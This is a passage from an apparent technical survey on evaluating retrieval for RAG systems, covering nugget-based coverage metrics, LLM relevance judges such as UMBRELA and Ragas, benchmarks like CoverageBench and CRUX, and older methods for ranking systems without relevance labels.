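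Suppose list A starts with P1, P2, P5 and list B with P4, P2, P5. In list A, P1 earns 1 for F1. P2 then earns 0.5 for repeating F1 and 1 for adding F2, so the total after the rank discount is 1 + 1.5/1.585 = 1.95. In list B, P4 earns 1 and P2 earns 2, for a total of 1 + 2/1.585 = 2.26. The best ordering of the collection is P2, P3, P4, P1, which totals 3.35. Alpha-nDCG@5 is therefore 0.58 for A and 0.68 for B. Moving P2 to the top of list B would raise its score to 0.79 without changing the facts it contains.

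### Sub-questions written from human summaries

An evaluator can also write the facts as questions. Ju, Verberne and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG*, present a framework called CRUX, in which an LLM writes sub-questions and grades from 0 to 5 how well each passage answers each of them. A sub-question counts as answered if at least one passage gets a 3 or more:

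Coverage = (sub-questions that at least one passage answers) / (all answerable sub-questions)

CRUX is reference-based, even though a model writes the questions and assigns the grades. The model writes the questions from a human-written summary of several news articles. This summary acts as a gold answer and is also the source of the user's query. Other methods derive sub-questions from the user's question alone, without such a record of what the documents report.

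The formula uses the best grade that any single passage receives. It can therefore count a sub-question as unanswered when two passages each hold half of the answer, even though a language model could combine them.

Ju and colleagues know which articles each summary draws on, so they can pick a small set of passages that together answer all the answerable sub-questions. On questions from DUC, an older collection for summarisation research, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 65% of the sub-questions when it wrote from this ideal set, 45% with the best real retriever and 27% with no passages. Better retrieval could make the answers much more complete, but the model still left out about a third of the facts when it had all of them.

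They then compared how passage scores and answer coverage ranked the retrieval pipelines. When each pipeline returned only as many passages as the ideal set contained, Kendall's tau between passage coverage and answer coverage was 0.68 on DUC and 0.84 on Multi-News, a second news collection. Tau between ordinary recall and answer coverage was lower, at 0.55 on DUC and 0.75 on Multi-News.

When the pipelines could return as many as 20 passages, coverage lost its advantage on DUC, where tau was 0.60 for coverage, 0.66 for recall and 0.70 for nDCG. On Multi-News, coverage still beat recall but not nDCG. Repeated passages probably do the most harm when there is little room, because each one then takes space that a missing fact could have filled.

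### Do passages with more facts lead to fuller answers?

If a language model gains little from a second passage that repeats a fact, a retriever's score for finding facts should predict the answer's completeness better than its score for finding relevant documents.

Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, ran the largest test of this. They built 15 retrieval stacks from five first-stage retrievers, each used alone and with each of two rerankers, which are slower models that reorder the top results. They connected the stacks to four pipelines that write answers with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-Researcher ran in two versions, one that searches with only the original query and one that adds two more. Bullet List writes ten queries and extracts facts from the results. LangGraph searches repeatedly, looking for gaps in what it has found before searching again. Each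 pipeline could process up to 50 documents.

The main test used 19 report requests from NeuCLIR, a TREC track whose collection holds over 10 million news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian. Each request is a paragraph describing a complex need. The answer score was the share of nuggets that the report stated and backed with a citation to a document containing them. The table gives Pearson's r between this score and two retrieval scores, alpha-nDCG on nuggets and nDCG on relevance labels. In the topic columns, each point is one combination of request and stack. In the system columns, each point is one stack averaged over all requests, and the relevance scores come from NeuCLIR's separate document retrieval task.

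| Pipeline | Topic level: alpha-nDCG | Topic level: relevance nDCG | System level: alpha-nDCG | System level: relevance nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher, one query | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| GPT-Researcher, three queries | 0.35 | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Bullet List | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| LangGraph | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

At the topic level, document relevance barely predicted whether a report would be complete, while alpha-nDCG predicted it moderately well. This is good evidence for using nuggets to diagnose individual complex requests. Part of the correlation may come from differences between requests, because a topic whose facts are easy to find may also be easy to write about.

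The case for nuggets is weaker in the system-level figures, which a team needs when choosing a retriever. For GPT-Researcher, relevance labels predicted the completeness of reports as well as nuggets did. Alpha-nDCG, which uses nuggets, was clearly better only for Bullet List, and even that gap is uncertain with only 15 stacks.

The gap was also small for short questions. On 55 questions from the 2024 RAG track, topic-level correlations were 0.32 to 0.44 for alpha-nDCG and 0.29 to 0.35 for relevance nDCG. At the system level, relevance nDCG was slightly ahead for all three pipelines tested. Samuel and colleagues suggest that a single highly relevant document can often answer a short question, so covering many facts matters less.

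LangGraph's reports depended little on the retriever. Its most complete reports came from BM25 with a reranker, one of the weaker stacks by alpha-nDCG. A pipeline that can rephrase its queries and search again may make up for a poor first list of results. If it does, a score of that list predicts less about the report.

In a further test on articles written from videos, alpha-nDCG had a correlation of −0.58 with the completeness of the article across ten stacks. The videos covered major events from 2015 to 2023, and the researchers think the model had already learned about them in training. Better retrieval was still associated with more accurate articles.

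These correlations also favor nuggets because the same list of facts defines both the retrieval score and the answer score. A useful fact that is missing from the list cannot affect either score. The comparison shows that nugget scores predict how complete an answer is, as the nugget writers defined completeness.

### Two tests that disagree

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much closer link between retrieved facts and good answers in *AuthTrace*. They wrote 2,099 questions about 860 essays by five modern Chinese authors and recorded the quotations needed to answer each one. An LLM judged how many of those quotations the passages retrieved by a system covered in substance. For each of five systems, the researchers averaged the results separately for questions that needed one, two, or at least three source documents. Across these 15 averages, answer correctness had a correlation of 0.96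 with recall and −0.39 with precision.

The figure of 0.96 partly reflects the types of question, because questions that need several documents are harder both to retrieve for and to answer. Even when the model received exactly the right quotations, its average correctness dropped from 82 out of 100 on questions with one source to 70 on those with three or more.

A second result in *AuthTrace* is more convincing because the researchers changed only the number of passages. Increasing it from 5 to 15 raised recall from 67% to 77% and halved precision, yet correctness rose from 55 to 61. Missing evidence therefore hurt that reader's answers more than extra text did.

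Tu and colleagues also changed the retrieved documents directly, with the opposite result. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model ten documents for each question from the 2024 RAG track and varied only how they chose them. The first method ranked documents by relevance, the second chose documents to cover nuggets it had predicted from the question, and the third used the real nugget labels. Subtopic recall was 0.79, 0.80 and 0.89, respectively, and the answers contained 24%, 27% and 25% of the nuggets. The difference between 27% and 25% was not significant. Choosing documents with the real labels gave the model more facts but did not make its answers more complete.

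The model's use of its documents limited its answers. When Tu and colleagues asked it to name the documents it had neglected and rewrite its answer, the share of vital nuggets that its answers fully supported rose from 0.34 to 0.42 after two rounds, with the same ten documents. The second and third answers could also be longer, at about eighteen sentences instead of twelve, but a longer first answer alone had not helped.

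The tasks differ enough to explain much of the disagreement. A question in *AuthTrace* has a concise answer that depends on specific quotations, so missing one can ruin the answer. Tu's model had to fit as many facts as possible into about twelve sentences and already had more facts than it used. Fact recall limits what an answer can support from its sources. Raising recall is most likely to help when the missing facts are essential and the model has the room and ability to use them.

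### What CoverageBench provides

Few collections record which documents contain which facts. *CoverageBench* adapts seven existing collections, five from TREC and two from CRUX, with 334 topics in total. Each topic comes with nuggets, links from the nuggets to documents, and six baseline rankings. Researchers can download these, along with instructions for obtaining the documents, which are all public.

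The kind of nugget varies by collection. In NeuCLIR, the nuggets are facts that people wrote as questions with answers. In CAsT, a collection of conversations, each later question from the user serves as a nugget of one broad topic. Fair Ranking uses attributes such as the region an article is about. A retriever can therefore score well there by covering many regions, whatever facts the articles contain, so Tu and colleagues left Fair Ranking out of their tests. An average over all seven collections is hard to interpret, and separate scores for each are more useful.

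Measuring recall over the added nuggets can reveal a loss of coverage that nDCG misses. In one baseline on NeuCLIR, reranking a dense retriever's results left nDCG@20 almost unchanged, at 0.82, but lowered subtopic recall@20 from 0.84 to 0.79. The reranker had moved up documents that contained nuggets, but together these documents covered fewer distinct nuggets.

### Facts that the gold answer leaves out

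Ru and colleagues define the gold answer as complete and correct, and their claim recall metric depends on both properties. The gold answer in the bridge example is incomplete because it omits the ship strike. As a result, list B would still score 0.75 if an irrelevant passage replaced P5. If the ship strike were added to the gold answer as a fifth fact, the original list B would score 4/5 = 0.80 and the version without P5 would score 3/5 = 0.60.

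Lengthening a gold answer can add claims that the user did not need, and every claim counts in the denominator of recall. Ru and colleagues used GPT-4 to turn short answers into long ones for six of the ten subject areas in the RAGChecker benchmark. The sub-questions in CRUX, by contrast, cover only what the writer of the summary chose to include, and Ju and colleagues acknowledge that these questions may be insufficient.

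Gold answers can also go out of date. Suppose an inquiry later corrects the year of the closure to 2019 and the collection gains a passage with the new date. A retriever that replaces P2 with the new passage loses credit for F2, while one that keeps returning P2 does not. The better retriever will therefore score lower until someone revises the gold answer.

Some questions have no settled answer. If engineers disagree about whether corrosion or the ship strike closed the bridge, scoring against a gold answer that gives only one cause gives no credit for evidence of the other. A list of nuggets can include both positions, for example that one report attributes the closure to corrosion and another to the ship strike, but whoever writes the list has to know about both.

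Other questions have no answer in the collection. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) generates such questions to test whether a system recognises them. It also generates questions that rest on a false premise or are too vague to answer. When the collection lacks the answer, there is no gold evidence to find, so recall is 0/0. *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) left such questions out when testing Ragas-style measures, because the measures cannot properly score a system that declines to answer. A high average recall therefore does not measure how a system handles questions it should refuse.

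### Errors in matching facts to passages

Even with a perfect gold answer, the judge can be wrong about what a passage supports. The Ragas documentation unintentionally includes an example. The question asks where the Eiffel Tower is, the gold answer says it is in Paris, and the only retrieved passage is "Paris is the capital of France." The printed score is 1.0, although the passage does not mention the tower. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may have used its own knowledge of where the tower is. Searching for the string "Paris" would have produced the same mistake.

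Rehman and colleagues compared a judge based on the same model with two people. All three decided whether retrieved passages supported 130 claims from gold answers about an anatomy textbook, a policy brief on social media and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The model's average agreement with the two people was 94% for the textbook, 99% for the policy brief and 82% for *Alice*. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was lower, at 0.35, 0.83 and about zero respectively.

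The passages supported nearly all the claims, so a judge that always answered "supported" would agree with people most of the time and still have a kappa of zero. The result for *Alice* is uninformative because one of the two people marked every claim as supported.

The textbook result is more worrying because GPT-4o-mini missed some of the gaps that context recall is meant to reveal. It gave an average context recall of 0.98, compared with 0.91 from the two people. They had a kappa of 0.88 with each other, so the unsupported claims were not especially ambiguous. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a stronger judge may do better, but high raw agreement would not be enough to show that.

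Linking nuggets to documents involves the same kind of judgment. No one had recorded these links for the 2024 RAG track, so *Beyond Relevance* and *CoverageBench* both use links from a Llama model. To check the links, the researchers treated a document as relevant if the model found any nugget in it. These judgments had 69% precision and 90% recall against the TREC assessors' relevance labels.

Samuel and colleagues attribute the low precision to a difference in definitions, because assessors could call a document relevant even if it contained no nugget. That would explain low recall, since the model would miss some relevant documents, but not why 31% of the documents in which the model found a nugget were not labeled relevant. The model may have found nuggets that were not there, or the assessors may have overlooked or discounted real ones. The check cannot distinguish these possibilities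 because it never tests whether a particular document contains a particular nugget.

*CoverageBench* has a more direct check for RAGTIME, a TREC track from 2025. If assessors found that a document supported a sentence and that the sentence covered a nugget, the document should contain the nugget. The model found 72% of these document-nugget pairs. The researchers then read 60 of the pairs it had missed and concluded that the document contained the nugget in only 17. If that sample is typical, the model's true recall is about 90%. The check does not measure how many of the links the model makes are false.

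A judge that grades on a scale also needs a threshold, and the choice affects the results. When Ju and colleagues raised the threshold from 3 to 5 on DUC, tau between passage coverage and answer coverage fell from 0.68 to 0.56.

### Testing the reference before using it

Sharma and colleagues test whether gold evidence is sufficient by giving a strong language model only that evidence and checking whether it answers correctly. With Claude Opus 5 as the reader, the evidence that people had marked was sufficient for 61% of questions in TechQA (IBM support documents), 64% in EnterpriseRAG-Bench (internal company documents), and 90% in RepLiQA (fictional texts). When the gold evidence is insufficient, a retriever can find all of it and still not give the language model enough information to answer.

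A reader can answer wrongly even when the evidence is sound. In *AuthTrace*, people checked 200 questions and found that the evidence supported the answer in 97% of them, yet the reader averaged only 77 out of 100 when given the complete gold evidence. The test is therefore best used to select questions for a person to inspect.

Sharma and colleagues run two further tests to find other faults in the gold evidence. In the first, they remove each piece in turn and check whether the reader then fails. If it still answers correctly, the question does not need that piece. In the second, they give the reader similar passages from elsewhere in the collection. If it can answer from those, the gold evidence is not the only valid evidence, and a retriever that finds the alternative loses points unfairly.

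CoverSynth applies related checks while it writes new questions. A program confirms that every quotation appears word for word in its source, and models check that the quotations are enough to answer the question. The resulting evidence was sufficient for 72% of questions on TechQA, 70% on EnterpriseRAG-Bench and 91% on RepLiQA. Each figure is slightly higher than the one for human-marked evidence on the same dataset.

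CRUX instead removes sub-questions that none of the source passages can answer. This keeps invented facts out of the denominator, so a retriever does not lose points for missing facts that the passages don't contain. Ju and colleagues warn that the filter can also hide knowledge that a good answer needs but the collection lacks.

None of these tests would detect the missing ship strike, because P1 to P4 are sufficient for the gold answer as written and every quotation from them would be genuine. To find it, someone has to read beyond the passages the answer's writer used, as the RAGTIME assessors did when they drew nuggets from a pool of many systems' results.

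## Judging passages from the question alone

The gold answer in the bridge example omits the ship strike, so finding P5 earns a retriever no credit. A judge that has only the question and the passages can still credit P5, because a ship strike would explain why a bridge closed. Such a judge may grade each passage separately, check which parts of the question the passages answer, or give a single verdict on the whole list.

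### Grading each passage

UMBRELA's prompt for grading passages comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues published the method in *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023). Upadhyay and colleagues report in their study of the 2024 RAG track that Bing had used language models, alongside expert human labellers, for most of its offline measurements since late 2022. The Bing team tested its method with a private version of GPT-4 and released no software. UMBRELA, which stands for "UMbrela is the Bing RELevance Assessor", reproduces the method with the public GPT-4o model.

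The prompt contains a query, one passage and the definitions of the four TREC grades. The model has to consider what the searcher probably wanted, rate how well the passage matches that intent and how trustworthy it is, and combine these ratings into a whole-number grade. It must return only the grade, so nobody can check whether it followed these steps. It must also judge trustworthiness from the text alone, because the prompt has no field for the publisher or the date.

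Evaluators can compute precision or nDCG from the grades as they would from human labels. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) applies the prompt unchanged to models other than GPT-4o, including smaller open ones.

*RAGVUE* (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026) uses a finer scale and a simpler total. Its judge rates each passage from 0 to 1, and the score is the share of passages rated at least 0.7. If the judge accepts P5, both bridge lists score 3/5 = 0.60. As with human labels, grading passages one at a time cannot distinguish the two lists.

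### Context relevance in the original Ragas

In 2023, Es and colleagues proposed measuring context relevance as the share of retrieved sentences that a model extracts as potentially helpful for answering the question. The model must copy these sentences unchanged and return "Insufficient Information" if it finds none.

Es and colleagues wanted to penalise unneeded text, because long inputs cost more and language models often fail to use information in the middle of them. The measure is therefore closer to precision than to recall. If each bridge passage were one sentence long, lists A and B would again score 0.60, and a retriever that returned only P5 would score a perfect 1.0.

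To test the measure, they took 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022 and had ChatGPT write a question about each. Every question came with two contexts, the page's introduction and a version padded with related but less useful sentences. Two people judged which context was more relevant and agreed about 95% of the time. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, context relevance matched their choice 70% of the time, where guessing would match 50%. The match was 63% when the model instead rated each context from 0 to 10, and 52% when it was asked to choose between the two.

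Es and colleagues found context relevance the hardest of their three measures to judge, and noted that ChatGPT struggled to pick out the crucial sentences from longer contexts. These results come from 50 questions and a 2023 model, so they are weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

### Breaking the question into parts

A judge can distinguish lists A and B if it first works out what the question asks for. Xie, Laban and colleagues (2024), in *Do RAG Systems Cover What Matters?*, had GPT-4 break 200 complex questions into about 4,000 sub-questions and sort them into core, background and follow-up. For the question of whether fresh or frozen vegetables are healthier, a core sub-question is how freezing affects the nutrients. How producers freeze vegetables is background, and how the two compare in price and taste is a follow-up that an answer can leave out.

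GPT-4 then receives one passage and one sub-question and decides whether any part of the passage answers the sub-question. If so, it must also identify the fragment that does, so that a person can check it. Its decisions matched human ones in 83 of 100 samples. Question-derived coverage is the share of sub-questions that at least one passage answers.

Suppose a model breaks the bridge question into three parts:

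| Sub-question | Passages in list A that answer it | Passages in list B that answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the bridge close? | P1, P2, P5 | P2, P5 |
| When did it close? | P2 | P2 |
| What replaced it? | None | P4 |
| Coverage | 2/3 = 0.67 | 3/3 = 1.00 |

The score favours B, as does recall against the gold answer. But B gets full marks here and only 0.75 against the gold answer. The new bridge alone is enough to answer what replaced the old one, so B loses no marks here for omitting the ferry.

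Xie and colleagues also calculate coverage for the system's answer, which helps locate failures. They tested three commercial answer engines by collecting the text of the web pages each one cited. For You.com, the cited pages answered 65% of the core sub-questions, but the engine's answers covered only 42%. When the pages answered a core sub-question, the engine's answer covered it about half the time. These figures leave out pages that the engine retrieved but did not cite.

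### Grades for partial answers

A passage may answer a sub-question only in part. Ju, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Search for Coverage*, used graded judgments to build SCOPE, a dataset for training retrievers to find passages that cover more of a question. It starts from about 90,000 queries in Researchy Questions, a collection drawn from Bing's logs, and uses sub-questions that GPT-4 had already written for them. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model graded, from 0 to 5, how well each candidate document answered each sub-question, and made 24.3 million judgments.

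For a document d and a set of sub-questions SQ, the coverage score is:

Coverage(d) = (sub-questions in SQ for which d has a grade of 4 or 5) / |SQ|

A grade of 4 allows minor gaps or inaccuracies, and a 3 means the gaps are noticeable. This formula scores a single document. To score a list, an evaluator has to combine the sub-questions answered by all the documents in it and count each one once.

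*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes queries of two or three sentences, called narratives, which the organisers generated from clusters of related search queries. One narrative concerns the effect of sport on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business. GPT-4.1 nano drafted up to ten sub-narratives from each narrative and its query cluster, and GPT-4.1 rewrote them to reduce overlap. People then reviewed each list and edited it where necessary.

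Human assessors and language models both used these lists to grade passages. A passage scores 0 if it is unrelated to the narrative, 1 if it is related but too general to address any sub-narrative, 2 if it addresses one, 3 if it addresses two or three, and 4 if it addresses four or more. In the sport example, a passage about sport's place in society scores 2, and one that also covers scholarships, business and the popularity of different sports scores 4.

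The two bridge lists tie again on this scale. P2 gets a 3 because it gives both the cause and the date, while P1, P4 and P5 each get a 2. Lists A and B therefore each contain one 3 and two 2s. The grades record how many parts a passage covers but not which ones, so nDCG does not reflect that list A covers the same part repeatedly.

TREC's procedure is also not strictly reference-free, because people approve the sub-narratives in advance. But the sub-narratives describe only what to look for, not the answers, so approving them requires much less knowledge of the collection than writing a gold answer does.

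### One verdict on the whole list

Some developers need only a yes or a no, for example to decide whether a system should answer or search again. Joren and colleagues call passages sufficient if a reader could infer the answer to the question from them. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), the judge receives the question and all the retrieved documents together and labels them "sufficient" or "insufficient". It does not receive a gold answer. (One version of the prompt in the paper's appendix has the descriptions of the two labels the wrong way round, so anyone copying it should swap them.)

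An accurate judge would label list A insufficient, because it has no information on what replaced the bridge, and list B sufficient. Averaging the verdicts over many questions gives the share for which the retriever found enough evidence. The judge reads all the passages at once, so it can combine partial evidence from several of them. The verdict alone does not show which part of the question lacks evidence.

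Sufficient passages can also be wrong. If the only passage with a date gives the wrong year for the closure, a reader can still infer an answer from it. Joren and colleagues check the system's final answers separately, using a model to compare them with gold answers.

### The case for working without references

The main advantage is that a team can score yesterday's user queries, or a retriever for a new subject, without first hiring people to label passages or write answers. Murugaraj and colleagues argue that gold references are expensive and transfer poorly to new domains. Their coverage measure needs no references, unlike context recall in Ragas. Judging without references also allowed Xie and colleagues to test commercial answer engines, whose underlying collections outsiders cannot label.

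Another advantage is that a judge can credit evidence that the writer of a gold answer overlooked. A retriever that returns only P4 and P5 finds one of the four facts in the gold answer about the bridge, so it scores 0.25. Yet P5 gives a real cause of the closure and P4 describes the replacement, so together they answer both halves of the user's question. However, the judge can also credit false evidence. A passage that wrongly attributes the closure to a flood appears to explain it too, and the judge can reject that passage only if another passage or its own knowledge contradicts it.

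The judge also labels every passage that a system returns, so no passage counts as irrelevant merely because it was outside a pool. This removes a bias against new kinds of retriever, but the judge still doesn't label documents that no system returned.

Scale is the easiest advantage to measure. In 2024, NIST's assessors made about 9,000 labels for the 27 questions they labelled entirely by hand. UMBRELA made about 108,000 labels, covering all 301 questions with an average of 360 passages each. In 2025, the assessors had time to label documents for only 22 of the 105 narratives, and only documents from each group's three highest-priority submissions.

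With more questions, the ranking of systems depends less on luck, but more labels do not correct an error that the judge makes consistently. On the 27 questions that UMBRELA and the assessors both labelled, UMBRELA graded an average of 225 passages per question above 0, compared with 157 for the assessors.

### Grades, comparisons and nuggets

A judge could compare passages instead of grading them. In *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) tested several judgment formats with GPT-4o on the Deep Learning tracks of 2019 to 2021 and on ANTIQUE, a set of open-ended questions from Yahoo Answers.

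In pointwise judging, the model reads one passage and answers yes or no, or gives a grade on UMBRELA's scale. In pairwise judging, it picks the more relevant of two passages. Arabzadeh and Clarke asked for each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the two answers disagreed. A passage's score is the number of comparisons it wins. Sampling kept this to fewer than seven comparisons per passage, since comparing every pair would require far too many model calls.

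Two nugget-based methods were also tested. Exam has a model write ten questions from the query alone and check each passage against them. AutoNuggetizer draws its nuggets from documents already judged relevant, so it is not reference-free.

The first test measured whether each format put individual passages in the same order as human grades did. When one passage had the query's highest human grade and the other had a 0, pairwise judging preferred the better one 91% of the time, compared with 79% for UMBRELA and 77% for the best nugget method. Between a top-graded passage and one with an intermediate grade, pairwise judging was right 71% of the time, while yes-or-no labels tied 77% of the time. Pairwise judging has this advantage partly because the test does not count a tie as agreement, and formats with few possible scores produce many ties.

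The second test concerned the order of whole retrieval systems. Arabzadeh and Clarke scored each system by how closely its ranking matched the nearest ideal ranking under each format's scores, which allowed them to treat all the formats alike. They then compared the resulting order of systems with the one from nDCG@10 and human labels. These are the values of Kendall's tau:

| Format | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
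|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.869 | 0.922 | 0.904 |
| UMBRELA's four grades | 0.920 | 0.894 | 0.890 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.911 | 0.852 | 0.816 |
| Exam, highest grade on any question | 0.881 | 0.890 | 0.863 |
| Exam, share of questions answered | 0.794 | 0.881 | 0.711 |
| AutoNuggetizer, all nuggets | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.769 |
| Human labels, scored the same way | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.916 |

Pointwise judging did best, even though pairwise judging had ordered individual passages better. Arabzadeh and Clarke note that the human judgments are also relevance grades, which may favour formats that resemble them. The nugget methods are also at a disadvantage because queries in these tracks are short, and a passage can answer one completely without addressing most of the ten questions that Exam generates. This probably explains why Exam did better when it scored a passage by its highest grade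 on any question than by the share of questions answered. The experiment supports pointwise grades for short queries but does not test whether a list of passages covers a complex question.

Outside such experiments, it also matters that pairwise scores show only which passage is better, not whether it is good. If all five passages are irrelevant, one may still win every comparison.

### Wording and cut-offs

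Small changes to the wording of UMBRELA's prompt can change a passage's grade. In the first version, which Upadhyay and colleagues published in June 2024, a passage had to contain "the exact answer" to get a 3. In the version for the RAG track later that year, a partial or complete answer was enough, provided the passage was dedicated to the query. P4 is entirely about the new bridge but does not explain why the old one closed. A judge following the instructions literally would give it a 2 under the first wording and a 3 under the second.

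The 2025 prompt also instructs the model to subtract one point if a passage includes some irrelevant information and two points if it includes a lot. A passage that answers three sub-narratives in the middle of a long page could therefore drop from 3 to 1, the grade for a passage that answers none. The scale described for the human assessors has no such deduction.

When grades measure how fully a passage answers a sub-question, the cut-off can matter even more. In SCOPE's 24.3 million judgments, the passage counts as answering the sub-question 42% of the time with a cut-off of 3, 30% with a cut-off of 4, and 8% with a cut-off of 5. With a cut-off of 5, the top 20 documents together cover less than half of the sub-questions on average. Ju, Yang and colleagues considered both 3 and 4 reasonable and chose 4 because it seemed to separate high-coverage from low-coverage documents more cleanly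 for training. That is a sensible reason for a training set, but it does not show that a reader would consider sub-questions graded 4 or higher to be answered.

Murugaraj and colleagues suggest running the same measure with several models and temperature settings (temperature controls how random a model's output is). They report agreement as one minus the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If the judges give a list 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, agreement is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Low agreement is a good reason for a person to look at the case, but high agreement is a weaker reason to trust the scores, because the judges may all share the same mistake.

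### Which parts belong to the question

The bridge question asks why the bridge closed and what replaced it, but not when it closed. Dropping the sub-question about the date lowers list A from 0.67 to 0.50 and leaves list B at 1.00. Adding a sub-question about temporary replacements to the original three lowers A to 0.50 and B to 0.75. The scores change with the sub-questions even though the passages stay the same, so evaluators should use the same sub-questions for every retriever they compare.

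People do not fully agree on which parts of a question matter. Xie and colleagues had five annotators classify 200 sub-questions as core, background or follow-up. The annotators matched the majority 75% of the time on average, and GPT-4 matched it 85% of the time when given examples. For a question about why the price of natural gas had risen, some annotators considered the current level of gas reserves essential and others considered it background. The categories affect the score, since You.com's cited pages answered 65% of core sub-questions but 40% of follow-ups.

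Sub-questions can also be only loosely related to the query. For example, the sub-questions for "Why are gas prices spiking?", a query in Researchy Questions, include how taxes and regulations affect gas prices in general. Ju, Yang and colleagues found the original queries too loosely connected to their sub-questions and had a model write new queries. The new version of this one is a request for a report on the factors that determine gas prices in the United States. Rewriting the query is acceptable for training data, but an evaluator scoring a real user's search cannot change what the user asked.

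The results in *RAGVUE* suggest that the effect can be large. Murugaraj and colleagues took 100 test items from StrategyQA, a dataset of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and used the dataset's own supporting facts as the retrieved passages. Recall against those facts would therefore be 1.0, but average coverage of the parts that the judge derived from the questions was only 0.50. Coverage was 0.33 for the question of whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. The judge may have asked for more than the questions needed, or the supporting facts may leave out steps that their writers took for granted. In either case, a coverage of 0.50 does not mean that the retriever missed half of the evidence.

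### A fuller statement of what the user needs

A traditional TREC topic gives human assessors a description of what the searcher wants and a narrative that explains which documents count as relevant. LLM judges often receive only the query, so they can accept any passage that fits some interpretation of the query.

In *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) had language models write the missing descriptions and narratives for the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks. Four open models then judged the passages. Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two judges, measures the agreement among them. The human figures in the table count every grade above 0 as relevant.

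| What the judges received | Judged relevant, 2019 | Judged relevant, 2020 | Agreement, 2019 | Agreement, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 70.7% | 63.4% | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Query and description | 65.8% | 58.2% | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Query and narrative | 60.1% | 51.5% | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| All three | 59.8% | 51.0% | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Human assessors' labels | 44.3% | 31.7% | – | – |

The fuller statement made the model judges stricter and somewhat more consistent with one another, and most of the change came from the narrative. With the fuller statement, the system rankings also depended slightly less on which teams had contributed passages to the pool. The model judges still accepted many more passages than the assessors had.

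Stricter and more consistent labels are not necessarily closer to human ones. On the 2019 queries, the largest judge, gpt-oss-120b, had a Cohen's kappa of 0.41 with the assessors when it was given no descriptions or narratives. Kappa fell to 0.37 when it used descriptions and narratives that a model had written from the query alone, but rose to 0.46 when that model had also seen one relevant and one irrelevant passage per query. For 2020, the three figures were 0.39, 0.40 and 0.45. The clear improvement therefore required two labelled passages per query, which take little preparation but mean the method is no longer reference-free.

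Keller and colleagues also tested the 2004 Robust track, which has full topics written by people. Kappa was 0.56 with those topics, 0.31 with versions that a model wrote from the query alone, and at most 0.44 when the model also had labelled examples. A model can write plausible relevance criteria, but it has to guess what the searcher meant. If a team can ask its users what they want to find out, a sentence or two from them would give the judge information that the query lacks.

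## Estimating quality from rankings, scores and model confidence

An LLM judge has to read every passage it grades, but other reference-free measures use only what the systems already produce. Some compare the documents that several retrievers return for the same query. Others use the scores a retriever gives its results, or the probabilities a language model assigns to the words of its answer.

### Ranking systems with random labels

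*Ranking Retrieval Systems without Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, Nicholas and Cahan, 2001) reports the experiment in which random labels made the best systems look like the worst. The experiment used human labels only to find the typical share of a pool that is relevant, which determined how many randomly chosen documents to count as relevant.

*Cheap IR Evaluation* (Roitero, 2020) gives the original results for five TREC collections. The average tau between the random-label ranking and the official one ranged from 0.37 to 0.49. It rose to 0.42 to 0.57 when a document entered the pool once for every system that had returned it, which made widely returned documents more likely to count as relevant. At a tau of 0.5, two rankings order three quarters of system pairs the same way.

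In 2003, Aslam and Savell, in *On the Effectiveness of Evaluating Retrieval Systems*, tested their explanation that random labels reward popularity. They dropped the labels and compared the sets of documents that each two systems returned:

similarity(S1, S2) = |Ret1 ∩ Ret2| / |Ret1 ∪ Ret2|

A system's score is its average similarity to all the others. On the same five collections, rankings based on these scores matched the official rankings about as well as rankings based on random labels, with a tau of 0.40 to 0.58. The similarity and random-label rankings agreed much more closely with each other (tau of 0.75 to 0.86).

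The bridge example shows how such a score can penalise the best list. Lists A and B share four of the six passages that appear in either, so their similarity is 4/6 = 0.67. Suppose a third retriever returns exactly the five relevant passages. Its list shares three passages with A and three with B, and each pair contains seven distinct passages, so both similarities are 3/7 = 0.43. The average scores are 0.55 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.43 for the perfect list.

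### Where the best systems end up

In *A Case for Automatic System Evaluation*, Hauff, Hiemstra and colleagues (2010) tried random labels on 16 TREC datasets and found tau values from 0.44 to 0.74. The share of documents drawn made little difference, so the method can work without any human labels.

Tau did not show whether the method had found the best system. The method ranked the best system 113th of 129 in TREC-8, where tau was 0.54, and first of 66 in a 2007 genomics track, where tau was 0.56.

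Hauff and colleagues attribute the worst estimation mistakes to systems that had human help, such as a person reordering the results by hand. Such systems return documents that automatic ones miss. Roitero likewise found that the method underrated systems with human help, even in tracks where they were not the best.

In three tracks on a large web collection, the best system was fully automatic, but the method ranked it 30th of 70, 32nd of 58 and 20th of 80, so human help cannot be the whole explanation. Teams comparing retrievers usually want to know which is best, and random labels are a poor guide to that, especially if one retriever works differently from the rest.

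### Combining the methods

Researchers have proposed many variations, such as giving more weight to documents that other systems rank highly. Roitero compared 17 methods on 14 TREC collections. The original random-label method was among the most accurate, and the top six did not differ significantly.

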